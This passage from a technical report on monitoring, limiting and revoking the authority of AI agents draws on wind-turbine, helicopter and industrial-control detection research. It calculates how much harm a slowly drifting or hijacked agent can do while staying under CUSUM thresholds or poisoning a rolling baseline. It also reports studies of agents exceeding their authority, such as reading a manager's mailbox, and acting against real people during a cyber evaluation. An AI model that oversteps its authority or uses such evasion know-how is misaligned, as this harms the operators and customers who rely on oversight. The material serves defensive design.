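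The design relied on a damaged bearing shedding enough metal to give a warning before the gear broke. In LN-OJF, the crack grew beneath the surface and released little debris. The chip detection system caught only 12% of particles from that part of the gearbox. If each particle independently had that chance of detection, the system would miss all of five particles 53% of the time and all of ten 28% of the time. Inspecting the detector more often wouldn't have revealed the particles that never reached it.

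Certification rules required gearboxes to have chip detectors but set no minimum performance standard for them. Accident Investigation Board Norway recommended adding one, but warned that an effective enough system might not be possible. The authorities also withdrew gears with bearings from one of the two suppliers and shortened the permitted life of the rest.

G-REDL's operator had an ambiguous signal and needed a better way to respond to it, but no threshold on the existing data would have given LN-OJF's operator a signal. A retailer whose agent can do harm without changing any recorded feature has the same problem as LN-OJF's operator. It has to record something else or give the agent less authority.

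### Lead times and false alarms in wind turbines

Wind farms provide better evidence of how often monitoring fails, because researchers can test detectors on recordings from both faulty and healthy turbines. *CARE to Compare* (Gück, Roelofs and Faulstich, 2024) presents 89 years of data from 36 turbines on three farms. Of the 95 cases in the data, 44 lead up to a fault and 51 show normal operation. Each case has a year of data for learning a baseline, followed by 4 to 98 days for testing the detector.

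An alarm in this benchmark requires many odd readings. Turbines report every ten minutes. While a turbine is in normal operation, a counter rises by one for each reading the detector flags and falls by one for each it doesn't, but never goes below zero. The alarm goes off when the counter reaches 72, which takes at least 12 hours. A detector that flags 60% of readings would take about 360 readings, or two and a half days. The method resembles CUSUM but is simpler, since it gives every reading equal weight.

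Gück and colleagues scored detectors on how much of each fault they caught and how early, how well they recognised normal operation, and how few false alarms they raised. Flagging readings at random scored 0.5. A neural network that learned to reconstruct normal readings reached 0.66, and a simpler method called an isolation forest did no better than random.

Liu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Chronologically calibrated PCA for wind-turbine SCADA health monitoring*, ran a stricter test on a later version of the data. They chose their settings using 23 turbines, then tested detectors on 37 cases from the other 13. Their main method, principal component analysis (PCA), summarises how a turbine's sensors normally vary together and gives high scores to readings that the summary reproduces badly. An isolation forest scores a reading by how easily random splits of the data separate it from the rest.

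| Detector | Faults caught, out of 18 | False alarms, in 19 normal cases |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest, original settings | 13 | 17 |
| Isolation forest, tuned settings | 12 | 9 |
| PCA, threshold from the data used for fitting | 13 | 12 |
| PCA, threshold from later healthy data | 5 | 4 |
| Average of the three largest sensor deviations | 7 | 4 |
| Differences from expected temperature and power | 0 | 0 |

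The original isolation forest raised alarms in 89% of normal cases and only 72% of faulty ones, so an alarm made a fault slightly less likely. PCA with a separately calibrated threshold flagged only 21% of normal cases, but it caught just 28% of faults. Nearly half the cases were faulty. If only one in 20 had been, about 6.5% of PCA's alarms would have been correct. Averaging the three largest deviations did at least as well as PCA, but there were too few turbines to tell which was better.

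PCA's results also differed between farms. On one farm it raised no false alarms but missed all five faults. All four of its false alarms came from another farm. An operator who looked only at false alarms would have thought PCA worked best on the first farm.

When the PCA detector flagged readings before a fault, the first flagged reading came a median of 18 days ahead, though this is based on only five cases and a single reading isn't enough for an alarm. Gigoni, Betti and colleagues (2019), in *A Scalable Predictive Maintenance Model for Detecting Wind Turbine Component Failures*, reported warnings up to two months ahead using past faults from 150 turbines. They then ran the system live for a year and detected several anomalies in time for operators to plan maintenance.

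Longer lead times appear in the literature, but they describe only successful predictions. *Data Requirements and Prediction Scaling for Long-Term Failure Forecasts in Wind Turbines* (Begun and Schlickewei, 2024) reviewed 43 studies that predicted failures at least two days ahead. Twelve reported lead times of 100 days or more, and the longest was 450 days. The review took each study's best predictions and disregarded false alarms and missed failures, so a detector that flagged every turbine every day would have a long lead time by this measure.

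The choice of baseline can also make lead time look long. In *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems*, Sánchez Andreu (2026) re-examined the median warning of 190 minutes before laboratory bearings failed, which an earlier version of the same work had reported. The baseline for each bearing had ended at 20% of its total life, a point nobody could have identified while the bearing was running. For 15 of the 17 bearings, the warning came within a minute of that point. The detector was reacting to the end of the baseline period, so the lead time was mostly the rest of the bearing's life.

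With baselines of a fixed length, the detector gave useful warnings for six of nine bearings, with a median warning time of 1.5 minutes. Ten simple vibration features gave useful warnings for all nine, with a median of 74 minutes. In a separate set of bearing tests, Sánchez Andreu found that a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of healthy readings flagged between 0.05% and 16.6% of other healthy readings. The threshold came from the same early readings used to fit the detector, not from held-back data. The worst false-alarm rate was more than 100 times the target, even though these machines had no prompts, customers or model updates to change their behaviour.

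### Where agents differ from machines

Mechanical wear usually gives engineers time to act, because a flaking bearing doesn't repair itself and the evidence tends to accumulate while someone arranges an inspection. LN-OJF was an exception, unusual enough that the manufacturer had not anticipated it. An agent can go from normal work to deleting a database in a single call, as happened at PocketOS. An alert that leads to an inspection next week is reasonable for a bearing, but it works for an agent only if the agent can't do much damage before then.

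Trip levels for machines also have a physical basis, because too much vibration makes moving parts touch or break, whatever the machine's history. Nothing comparable happens when refunds reach 32% of an agent's calls. The nearest equivalent to a trip level for an agent is a limit on consequences, such as the total it can refund in an hour. Like the compressor's default limits, this would work on the agent's first day. The retailer could then use its drift score to decide what to inspect, as plants do with vibration trends.

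Engineers can set limits using failure records from fleets of similar machines. Operators of AI agents have far fewer such records, and a new model can make the old ones less relevant. Even a large fleet doesn't guarantee good records, though. Fewer than 10% of the planet gears in these helicopters reached their intended service life before inspectors rejected them. According to Accident Investigation Board Norway, the manufacturer didn't systematically examine the rejected gears or cut any open during overhaul, so nobody knows whether some already had hidden cracks like LN-OJF's. A retailer loses the same kind of evidence if it restarts an agent after a halted session without finding out why it halted.

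Finally, an attacker who controls an agent can adapt to monitoring, whereas a bearing wears the same way whether or not anyone measures it. ISO can publish its vibration limits without making any machine more dangerous, unless an intruder has taken over the control system. But an attacker could use a published drift threshold to decide how much to steal. Voting among detectors is also weaker against an attacker. The calculation for two out of three sensors assumes that most faults occur by chance and rarely coincide, but an attacker would look for a change in behaviour that all three detectors miss.

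## Can harmful behaviour stay close enough to normal to go unnoticed?

Yes, small, steady harm can go unnoticed because a detector has to tolerate some random variation to avoid constant false alarms. If the harm changes a feature that the baseline measures, the operator can estimate how much will go undetected. That estimate doesn't cover harm that leaves the telemetry unchanged, or harm that the agent was already doing when the operator recorded its baseline.

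### How much a steady drift can do before an alarm

Detection theory usually assumes that drift has a fixed size. Under that assumption, the detection delay for CUSUM, the detector that adds up evidence over successive calls, grows only with the logarithm of $\gamma$, the mean time between false alarms. Ramtin and colleagues asked what happens when an adversary knows $\gamma$ and chooses the size of the drift based on it.

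Their 2025 paper models a healthy measurement as random variation around a fixed average. Drift moves that average by $\mu$ standard deviations per call, and the harm is the total movement before the alarm, or $\mu$ times the delay. With a threshold of $h$, CUSUM has

$$\gamma = \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(e^h - h - 1\right), \qquad \text{delay} = \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(e^{-h} + h - 1\right).$$

These are the finer formulas from the refund example, with $\mu^2/2$ as the KL divergence. Now suppose the drift shrinks as $\gamma$ grows, so that $\mu = c/\sqrt{\gamma}$ for some constant $c$. The first formula becomes $e^h - h - 1 = c^2/2$, so $h$ depends only on $c$. Dividing the second formula by the first gives

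$$\frac{\text{delay}}{\gamma} = \frac{e^{-h} + h - 1}{e^h - h - 1},$$

which is therefore constant as well. The delay now grows in proportion to $\gamma$ instead of its logarithm. With $c = 1$ it is about $0.56\gamma$, so a drifting agent runs for more than half as long before an alarm as a healthy one does.

Multiplying the delay by $\mu$ gives the harm:

$$\text{harm} = \sqrt{\gamma} \times \frac{\sqrt{2}\left(e^{-h} + h - 1\right)}{\sqrt{e^h - h - 1}}.$$

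The factor after $\sqrt{\gamma}$ is never more than about 0.77, a value it reaches when $h \approx 2.15$ and $\mu \approx 3.3/\sqrt{\gamma}$. The greatest possible harm therefore grows as $\sqrt{\gamma}$. For a $\gamma$ of 10,000 calls, the formulas give these results:

| Drift per call, in standard deviations | Average delay, in calls | Accumulated drift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
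| 0.1 | 605 | 61 |
| 0.033 | 2,330 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 5,640 | 56 |
| 0.001 | 9,370 | 9 |

CUSUM catches the abrupt shift in the first row quickly. The drift in the last row lasts much longer but adds up to little harm. Raising $\gamma$ to 1,000,000 makes false alarms a hundred times rarer, but it also multiplies the worst case by ten, to about 770 standard deviations over 233,000 calls. CUSUM still catches the abrupt shift after about 24 calls, and the harm from that shift rises by 60%.

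The square root comes from how random variation adds up. The sum of 10,000 independent measurements has a standard deviation 100 times that of a single measurement, so an extra 77 spread over a few thousand calls is hard to distinguish from chance.

Suppose the retailer monitors the size of each refund, which has a standard deviation of $30, and accepts one false alarm every 10,000 refunds, or every five days. In the worst case, the agent overpays an average total of about $2,300 over slightly more than a day before the alarm goes off. If the retailer accepts only one false alarm every 1,000,000 refunds, the worst-case average rises to $23,000 over nearly four months. A retailer that refunds $80,000 a day could probably absorb either loss.

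But staff could easily dismiss the alarm. At a threshold of 2.15, the recent data are only about nine times as probable under drift as under healthy behaviour, even when measured from the starting point that most favours drift. If staff dismiss the alarm and restart the detector, the overpayments continue.

### What the calculation assumes

The formulas assume independent measurements, a steady drift, and a healthy average that the operator knows exactly. They are only approximate for separate observations, such as tool calls. In 2026, Ramtin and colleagues showed that the formulas become accurate as the drift shrinks, provided the amount by which the score overshoots the threshold also becomes negligible. They proved this for normally and exponentially distributed data, but refund amounts probably follow neither distribution.

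The results in the table also depend on knowing the size of the drift in advance, because each row uses a CUSUM tuned to that row. In the same model, a CUSUM tuned to an abrupt shift of one standard deviation allows up to about 290 standard deviations of harm from a smaller drift, nearly four times the worst case in the table. A CUSUM tuned to the drift of 0.033 allows no more than about 77, whatever the size of a steady drift, but it takes about 66 calls to catch the abrupt shift instead of 15.

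An operator worried about gradual losses should therefore tune at least one detector to a smaller drift than seems natural. None of this limits the harm from a single very large call, which can do all its damage before the detector scores it.

### Judging a detector by the harm it leaves possible

An attacker who can see the detector's score and adjust to it at every step might never trigger an alarm. Detection rates can't be used to compare detectors against such an attacker, because they are all zero. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues instead proposed measuring how far an undetected attacker could push a dangerous quantity per unit of time, and plotting this against the expected time between false alarms. The better detector allows less harm at the same frequency of false alarms.

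In one experiment on a room-sized water-treatment plant, an attacker falsified the reported water level. The tank would overflow once the true level was 0.3 metres above the reported one. The researchers ran 20 undetected attacks, which lasted 40 minutes on average. A detector that judged each reading separately could prevent an overflow only with a threshold low enough to cause many false alarms. A form of CUSUM, which adds up deviations over time, prevented an overflow with one false alarm every 170 minutes.

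That is still more than eight false alarms a day, estimated from only eight hours of normal operation. But most of the earlier detectors that Urbina and colleagues surveyed judged each reading separately, so much of the field had the weakness found in the comparison.

A better model of normal behaviour also helped. In another part of the plant, water that was too acidic would damage the filters. An undetected attacker needed more than five minutes to make the water that acidic with the most detailed of three models in place, and less than three minutes with either of the others. None of the models could prevent the damage indefinitely.

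The retailer could use the same measure, expressed as the dollars a day that an agent could misdirect without triggering an alarm. Trusted staff would have to estimate this amount in a copy of the system, since nobody should test theft on real customers. False alarms are best counted on real sessions, for the reasons McHugh gave about simulated network traffic.

A stronger guarantee against false alarms leaves room for more harm. *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* (Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2019) studies a detector that scales its sensors' deviations to their usual variation, squares them, and raises an alarm when their sum exceeds a threshold. With two sensors and normally distributed noise, a threshold of about 6 gives a 5% false-alarm rate. If the operator knows only the mean and variance of the noise, the threshold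 must be 40 to guarantee the same rate. An attacker can then push the readings about 2.6 times as far at every step without being detected.

### When the baseline learns the harm

The limits so far assume a fixed baseline. If the operator keeps recomputing it from recent behaviour, a gradual shift toward harmful behaviour can become part of the baseline, as in the refund agent's 12-week drift.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how quickly this can happen for a simple detector. The baseline is the average of $n$ past observations, and the detector accepts a new observation if it lies within a distance $r$ of that average. Every accepted observation then updates the average. Since none can lie further away than $r$, each one moves a rolling average by at most $r/n$. Someone who controls all the new data can therefore move the baseline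 by

$$\frac{i}{n} \text{ radii}$$

after $i$ observations. If the baseline instead keeps all the data it has ever received, each new observation counts for less than the one before. The total movement is then at most

$$\frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{1}{n+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+i} \;\le\; \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right).$$

For a baseline of 28,000 sessions and 2,000 new sessions a day, the shortest times are as follows.

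| Movement of the baseline | Rolling two-week baseline | Baseline that keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 14 days | 24 days |
| 2 radii | 28 days | 89 days |
| 3 radii | 42 days | 267 days |

Keeping all past behaviour in the baseline makes it much slower to manipulate, but also slow to adapt to a legitimate change, such as a new model. A larger rolling window is a compromise.

Kloft and Laskov also tested a rolling baseline of 250 real web requests against attacks from 20 classes. Each new request replaced the old one most similar to it. They had hoped this would make manipulation harder, but it didn't help much. Replacing at most 35% of the baseline was enough to make each attack look normal.

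The picture is much better if the attacker supplies only a share $\nu$ of the data. When the baseline is $D$ radii from its proper place, the attacker's data push it further away by an average of $\nu/n$ per observation. The ordinary data pull it back by $(1-\nu)D/n$. These balance when

$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

An attacker who supplies 5% of the data therefore cannot move the baseline by more than about 5% of the radius on average, however long the attack lasts. With half the data, the limit is a full radius.

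This result depends on the detector continuing to accept ordinary data. If the baseline moves far enough, the detector rejects some ordinary sessions, which then no longer pull the baseline back, so the attacker's share of the accepted data rises. Kloft and Laskov propose monitoring the false-alarm rate and, if it passes a set limit, returning to a saved, safe baseline and temporarily stopping updates. With a false-alarm limit of 1%, an attacker who supplies 5% of the data can move the baseline by at most 6.3% of the radius, instead of 5.3%.

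One dishonest customer is unlikely to supply 5% of the refund agent's sessions, but someone who has taken over the agent can influence all of them, and the bound then offers no protection. If 20 similar agents share a baseline and one is compromised, the attacker can influence only 5% of the data. This is a reason to pool agents, even though a shared baseline has to allow a wider range of behaviour.

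Another approach is to calculate the baseline so that unusual data has less influence. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) evaluated ways to corrupt the training data of a network detector based on principal component analysis, then developed a defence. The median is a simple example of a robust method. If refunds make up 20% of calls on 11 days of a fortnight and 40% on the other three, the mean rises to about 24%, but the median stays at 20%. The median offers no protection if refunds rise to 22% on all 14 days, because it rises to 22% as well.

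### Harm that was normal from the start

An agent can exceed its instructions without an attacker or any change in its behaviour. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that used data or tools beyond what their task justified, because the extra access seemed useful. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email and supplies the contact details, but the agent also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

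Cao and colleagues built 648 tasks in seven areas, such as finance and workplace software. Each task offered a legitimate way to finish and a tempting shortcut that went beyond the agent's authority. The tempting details described a situation without telling the agent to do anything, which distinguishes the test from prompt injection. Fixed rules identified unauthorised calls, and a language model judged whether the agent had completed the task. The study covered 13 models and 25,207 runs. Here are five of the models, each using its tools without an additional planning framework:

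| Model | Completed the task | Exceeded its authority | Completed the task within its authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 93% | 61% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 57% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 92% | 43% | 53% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 83% | 24% | 63% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 27% | 3% | 25% |

The models that completed at least 90% of tasks exceeded their authority in 43% to 61% of runs. Llama-4-Maverick rarely exceeded its authority, mainly because it completed few tasks. Ministral-3-14B completed the most tasks within its authority, although seven other models had higher overall success rates.

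The tasks didn't generally force agents to overstep. In 86.18% of the tasks analysed, at least one run finished the work without an unauthorised call. However, a person who checked 20 tasks judged that only 70% had a feasible legitimate route, so part of the measured overreach may come from faulty tasks.

The study was a stress test, and an automatic check normally kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs included a shortcut, so these rates don't show how often deployed agents overstep. Half of those trials used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which then had the highest rate in the study, so the selection may have inflated its rate.

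The most worrying result for drift detection is that the overreach was consistent. When a model repeated the whole set of tasks, the standard deviation of its overall rate of overreach was less than two percentage points. In the three models that overstepped most, a task that led to an unauthorised call at least once did so in about 83% to 86% of runs. A baseline recorded from such an agent would include the overreach, so the agent's drift score would stay low while it kept reading the manager's mailbox and rise if it stopped.

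People reviewing the baseline runs could notice this, but they would have to check whether the agent needed each piece of data, because its final email might look fine. Removing the agent's access to the mailbox would be more reliable than review.

Unnecessary data gathering was the most common fault and tended to happen in the first half of a run. In the second half, agents more often expanded the task or carried on after they should have stopped. Cao and colleagues suggest limiting early data gathering and checking later whether the task is complete. A framework that made agents plan before acting reduced Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's overreach from 61% to 8% of runs, but among runs that stayed within bounds, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%.

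Real agents have overstepped their tasks outside such benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which agents took sustained action against real people, which their task did not call for. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, added real-time monitoring, and tightened restrictions on the agents' internet access.

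### A single act that looks ordinary

A refund to a thief can have the same amount, timing and sequence of calls as a refund to an honest customer. CUSUM adds 0.223 to its score for either one. Accumulating evidence doesn't help when there is only one harmful act. Lowering the threshold doesn't help either, because the detector would flag honest refunds just as often.

The recorded features limit how well any detector can separate harmful behaviour from normal behaviour. Suppose 1% of honest refunds and 5% of thefts exceed $500, and the records are otherwise identical. Flagging every refund above $500 catches 5% of thefts and wrongly flags 1% of honest refunds, and no algorithm using the same records can catch more thefts without raising more false alarms.

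Better evidence can make harmful behaviour easier to detect even when it looks normal. If 2% of honest refunds and 90% of thefts have no matching return at the warehouse, flagging refunds without a return catches 90% of thefts at a 2% false-alarm rate. A missing return isn't a sign of drift, since the agent may be behaving exactly as it always has while a customer deceives it.

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning might also reveal why the agent made an ordinary-looking call. The operator can't count on this, because AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening.

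### Frozen references and cumulative limits

Comparing the agent with a frozen reference as well as a rolling baseline prevents harm that builds up gradually from being counted as normal. The frozen reference restores the conditions for the $\sqrt{\gamma}$ limit but can't improve on that limit. It also still treats any harm in the original data as normal.

A cumulative limit applies whether or not the agent's behaviour looks suspicious. Suppose the refund agent pays out an average of $80,000 a day, with a standard deviation of $2,500. A daily limit of $90,000, four standard deviations above the average, would almost never block legitimate refunds. It would still allow about $10,000 of extra refunds on a typical day, or $300,000 over 30 days.

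A 30-day limit can be much tighter. If daily refunds vary independently, the 30-day total has an average of $2.4 million and a standard deviation of about $13,700. A limit four standard deviations above the average leaves room for only about $55,000 of extra refunds. The retailer should use both limits, since the daily one contains sudden losses and the 30-day one slow losses. Product recalls and Christmas make real refunds less regular than this, so the margins would have to be wider or a person would have to approve exceptions.

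A limit on total refunds would not stop a hijacked agent from sending genuine customers' refunds to someone else, because the total would not change. The guaranteed maximum loss is therefore the full $90,000 a day, not the $10,000 margin. Allowing refunds only to the original payment card, up to the purchase price, would remove most of that risk.

The retailer can limit access to customer data in the same way. The agent looks up an average of 3.5 orders per session, so a limit of 20 different customers per session would rarely affect legitimate work, and it would cut a theft of 200 customers' details to 20. A separate limit across sessions would cap the total taken through repeated thefts. The payment and order systems should enforce these limits so the agent can't change them.

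### Checking outcomes

Outcome checks look for the harm itself, for example by comparing refunds with returned goods and bank statements. They can catch harm even when the agent's behaviour hasn't changed, but often only after days or weeks. The evidence must also come from a source the agent can't alter.

Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021), in *Grounds for Suspicion*, show why that independence matters. In their simulation, an attacker gradually falsified the level reading of a chemical reactor, so the controller kept raising the real level. The reactor overflowed 34 hours after the attack began, and no alarm went off. Measuring how close the reported level was to the danger point wouldn't have helped, because the report was false.

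Azzam and colleagues instead calculate whether a plant could reach an unsafe state without its detector raising an alarm, and how close it might already be. Their system warns operators when the danger is high enough, even without signs of an attack, but people must first build a model of each plant. The retailer could use a much simpler version. It would add up how much the agent might have lost since the last bank reconciliation while staying within every limit, and bring the next reconciliation forward if the total grew too large.

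Random audits are another check that an attacker can't avoid by looking normal. If staff investigate a random 2% of refunds, or 40 a day, and always recognise a theft when they investigate one, a single theft has a 98% chance of escaping. The chance that every theft in a series escapes falls to 36% for 50 thefts and 13% for 100. Audits are therefore useful against repeated harm but do little to stop one expensive mistake.

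## What is taken away, how fast, and how is it restored?

An operator can take away an agent's authority by blocking its next call, removing a tool, cancelling its credentials, disabling its identity or ending its process. Some of these work within seconds, but others let the agent keep acting for an hour or more. Queued jobs and sub-agents can keep running even longer. Slow revocation of the refund agent can therefore cost more than slow detection.

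### Ways to take authority away

The quickest option is to refuse the agent's next tool call. This requires a gateway, which is software that the agent's calls pass through. The gateway can refuse one refund and still allow the next look-up, so a wrong decision does little damage, but it can't stop a call that goes around it.

Removing a tool lasts longer. The retailer could delete the refund tool from the list it gives the model, but an agent that can also run commands might still contact the payment system directly with the same credentials. Having the payment system reject the agent's refunds is safer.

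Agents usually prove their identity with temporary access tokens. The operator can cancel a token, or refuse to renew it and let it expire. Expiry is slower but very reliable, because no message has to reach the services that accept the token. Shorter lifetimes reduce the wait but make every agent depend on the identity system. If tokens lasted five minutes, a ten-minute outage would halt all the retailer's agents.

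Disabling an agent's identity prevents it from obtaining new tokens but may not cancel the ones it already holds. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends attaching a deny-all policy to the agent's role, the AWS identity that carries its permissions. AWS checks a role's policies on each request, so the policy also blocks requests made with credentials AWS issued earlier. Investigators can still examine the role. If a retailer's agent also has a password for an outside payment company, the policy does not affect that password, and the retailer would have to cancel it separately.

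Ending the agent's process stops the model from choosing new actions. AWS warns against doing only this, because someone could restart the agent with the same identity and permissions. Many platforms also restart crashed software automatically, and a thief who has copied the agent's token can still use it after the agent stops.

Some agents have no identity of their own to disable. According to PowerDMARC, an email-security company, when an agent uses a person's delegated permissions in Microsoft's system, the access policy evaluates the person, so a policy that blocks risky agents has no effect. Other agents have their own user accounts, and Microsoft says organisations must create a parallel policy for those.

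### From alarm to effect

Suppose that at 14:00 the refund agent's calls shift from 70% look-ups, 20% refunds and 10% emails to 60%, 25% and 15%. Its tokens last 75 minutes, about the average for Microsoft's standard access tokens. The agent can start sub-agents, and the payment system pays refunds in batches.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The drift begins |
| 14:20 | The agent renews its token, which now lasts until 15:35 |
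| 14:25 | The agent starts a sub-agent, whose own token lasts until 15:40 |
| 14:27 | The CUSUM detector raises an alarm |
| 14:29 | The identity system rates the agent as high risk and refuses it new tokens |
| 15:35 | The agent's token expires |
| 15:40 | The sub-agent's token expires |
| 16:00 | The payment system pays the refunds that both agents had queued |

A dashboard would show the agent as blocked from 14:29, but the last refund goes out 91 minutes later.

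A cancelled token keeps working at many services because they check tokens without contacting the identity system. A self-contained token carries a digital signature that the service can verify by itself, but this check does not detect a cancellation. The OAuth standard for token revocation, RFC 7009 (2013), suggests either a separate channel between the identity system and the service or short-lived tokens. It also warns that a cancellation may take time to spread between servers.

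RFC 7009 also relies on the application that holds a token to request its cancellation, for example when a user logs out. A hijacked agent won't do this, so the operator needs administrator controls in the identity system. Cancelling a refresh token, which an application uses to obtain new access tokens, should also cancel access tokens from the same authorisation if the server supports this. A sub-agent with a separate authorisation would keep its access.

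Services can instead check with the identity system whether a token is still valid. Checking on every call removes most of the delay before a cancellation takes effect but adds traffic, so a service may store the result and reuse it for a few minutes. A cancelled token then keeps working until the stored result expires.

Under the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, finalized in September 2025, the identity system sends the service a message when something changes instead of waiting for a request. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, defines the message for a revoked session. The identity system and the service must both support the standard, and the service decides how to respond. Microsoft warns of delays of up to 15 minutes in its own version, continuous access evaluation.

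None of this stops the queued refunds, because the payment system pays them using its own credentials. The retailer would have to label each queued job with the agent and session that created it, then hold that agent's jobs when it revokes the agent's authority.

Sub-agents require a similar record. *MI9* keeps a graph of which permissions each agent passed to which sub-agents, and gives those permissions an expiry date. In *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, Sharif (2026) proposes that revoking a parent agent should automatically revoke all its descendants. This works only if the system has recorded every descendant. If a parent had shared its password with an unregistered helper, revoking the parent would leave the helper running.

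### What the delay costs

The harm an agent can do before it loses its authority is roughly

$$\text{harm} = r \times c \times (T_d + T_r),$$

where $r$ is the number of actions per minute, $c$ the average harm per action, $T_d$ the detection delay and $T_r$ the revocation delay, both in minutes. CUSUM's detection delay is usually in calls, so the operator has to convert it first.

The refund agent makes 10,000 calls a day, or 6.94 a minute. If the detector raises a false alarm once every 10,000 calls on average, it takes about 185 calls, or 26.6 minutes, to detect drift. The drifted agent makes five extra refunds in every 100 calls. If none of them is deserved and the average refund is $40, the drift costs $2 per call.

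| Revocation delay | Total time | Calls after drift begins | Undeserved refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because a gateway blocks the next call | 27 minutes | 185 | $370 |
| 15 minutes | 42 minutes | 289 | $580 |
| 75 minutes | 102 minutes | 706 | $1,410 |
| 24 hours | 24 hours 27 minutes | 10,185 | $20,400 |
| 7 days | 7 days 27 minutes | 70,185 | $140,400 |

The last two rows use figures from AEBA, which recommends that systems store an agent's revocation status for no more than 24 hours in high-criticality uses and seven days in others. Even 24 hours is far too long for an agent that pays out money.

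Faster revocation can also let the retailer use a less sensitive detector. Raising CUSUM's threshold so that false alarms come every 1,000,000 calls instead of every 10,000 increases the detection delay from 27 to 54 minutes. With a 15-minute revocation delay, the total is 69 minutes. The more sensitive detector with a 75-minute token takes 102 minutes and raises a hundred times as many false alarms. The retailer should therefore shorten its token lifetimes before lowering its threshold.

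These figures describe a gradual drift, and a hijacked agent can work much faster. In a hypothetical attack from Sharif, an agent attempts 15 payments of $5,000 in 30 seconds. If every payment succeeded, $75,000 would be lost before the alarm. If revocation then took five minutes, the agent could spend another $750,000 at the same rate, so about 90% of the loss would come from the delay after the alarm.

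### Work left half done

Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can do harm, particularly in trading. Suppose the drifting trading agent in MI9's example has bought $10 million of shares and is selling futures in ten equal steps to protect against a market fall. Halting it after the fourth sale would leave $6 million of shares unprotected, and a 2% fall would then lose $120,000. If the agent was working properly, letting it finish would have avoided that loss.

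The position limit that MI9 puts on the agent should block trades that increase the overall risk rather than simply cap the number of trades, because a cap would stop the agent from completing its protective sales. If the operator suspects that an attacker controls the agent, a person or a separate program should close the position instead.

The refund agent's tasks are simpler, but a halt can still leave them half-finished. If the halt comes after the refund but before the email, the customer receives money with no explanation. It is worse if the connection breaks after the agent requests a refund but before it receives confirmation, because the payment system may or may not have paid, and an agent that restarts the task could pay twice.

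Engineers prevent duplicate refunds by giving each intended refund a unique identifier, which the agent includes in every retry. The payment system ignores a second request with the same identifier. The identifier has to come from the order rather than the session, because a new agent will handle the task in a new session.

For each halted session, the retailer therefore needs a list of which actions the agent completed, which it hadn't started and which have an unknown result. AWS recommends taking a snapshot of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations before revoking its credentials. This preserves the evidence, but the agent can keep acting during the snapshot. If that took two minutes, the refund agent would make about 14 more calls, and the agent in Sharif's example would attempt another 60 payments, worth $300,000 in total. It would be better to block payments first,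 then take the snapshot and revoke the remaining access.

AWS also recommends circuit breakers for workflows that depend on the halted agent. When the agent is unavailable, these workflows switch to a safe alternative instead of failing. The retailer could send complaints to staff if it had enough people to handle 2,000 sessions a day.

### Four levels of containment

*MI9* has four levels of containment, which give an operator options between letting an agent run and shutting it down. At the first level, the agent keeps all its authority but is monitored more closely. The second intervenes in its planning, for example by preventing it from adopting a new goal. The third restricts its tools, and the fourth isolates it from the systems it was working on.

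For the refund agent, closer monitoring might mean staff reading a sample of its refunds that afternoon. This gathers evidence but prevents no harm, so it suits a weak alarm about an agent that can't do much damage. Removing the refund tool leaves the agent able to answer delivery queries, which make up half its calls in the earlier example. Intervening in the agent's planning is harder, because some agent frameworks expose only actions to outside software. An operator using one would probably have to go straight from monitoring to restricting tools.

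Human approval is another intermediate step. In an example from *MI9*, a manager has to approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds of the agent requesting it, and the monitor reports a violation if no approval arrives. This prevents harm only if the bank holds the transfer until the manager approves it, because otherwise the money will already have gone when the monitor reports the violation.

MI9's rule checker could halt a legitimate workflow by mistake, although the paper says it never will and treats such a halt as a worse error than occasionally missing a violation. If a manager approves an action within the time limit, after 50 seconds, but a network delay holds up the record of the approval, the checker could report a violation that never happened. It could also halt legitimate work by correctly enforcing a badly written rule.

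### Automation that can only tighten

RiskGate, the software design in Marín and Chaudhary's framework, lets automation tighten an agent's restrictions but not loosen them. If one check blocks an action, no later check can unblock it. The automatic controller can restrict an agent gradually, and it has a kill switch as a last resort.

This rule prevents an attacker who fools the automatic controller from using it to gain more authority, but it also makes false alarms accumulate. Suppose each alarm moves the refund agent up one of MI9's four levels. With one false alarm a day and nobody restoring its authority, a healthy agent would end up in isolation after about four days. Marín and Chaudhary have not evaluated RiskGate empirically, so there are no measurements of how often this would happen or how much harm the rule would prevent.

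A person therefore has to review restrictions regularly, and frequent false halts pressure that person to loosen the threshold. For the 60/25/15 drift, adding one to CUSUM's threshold nearly triples the time between false alarms and delays detection by only about 40 calls, or six minutes. Each increase also raises the worst-case harm from a drift too small to notice by about 65%, because that harm grows with the square root of the time between false alarms. Five increases, each of which looks reasonable on its own, would raise the refund agent's worst case from about $2,300 to $28,000.

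A retailer could make the alarm threshold harder to raise by letting the staff on duty restore an agent after a false halt, but allowing threshold changes only at a scheduled review. The reviewers would look at every alarm from the past month and recalculate the worst-case harm before agreeing to an increase. They should also check whether the alarms share a cause, such as an outdated baseline, because fixing that cause would reduce false halts without letting an attacker do more harm before the agent is halted.

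### Giving authority back

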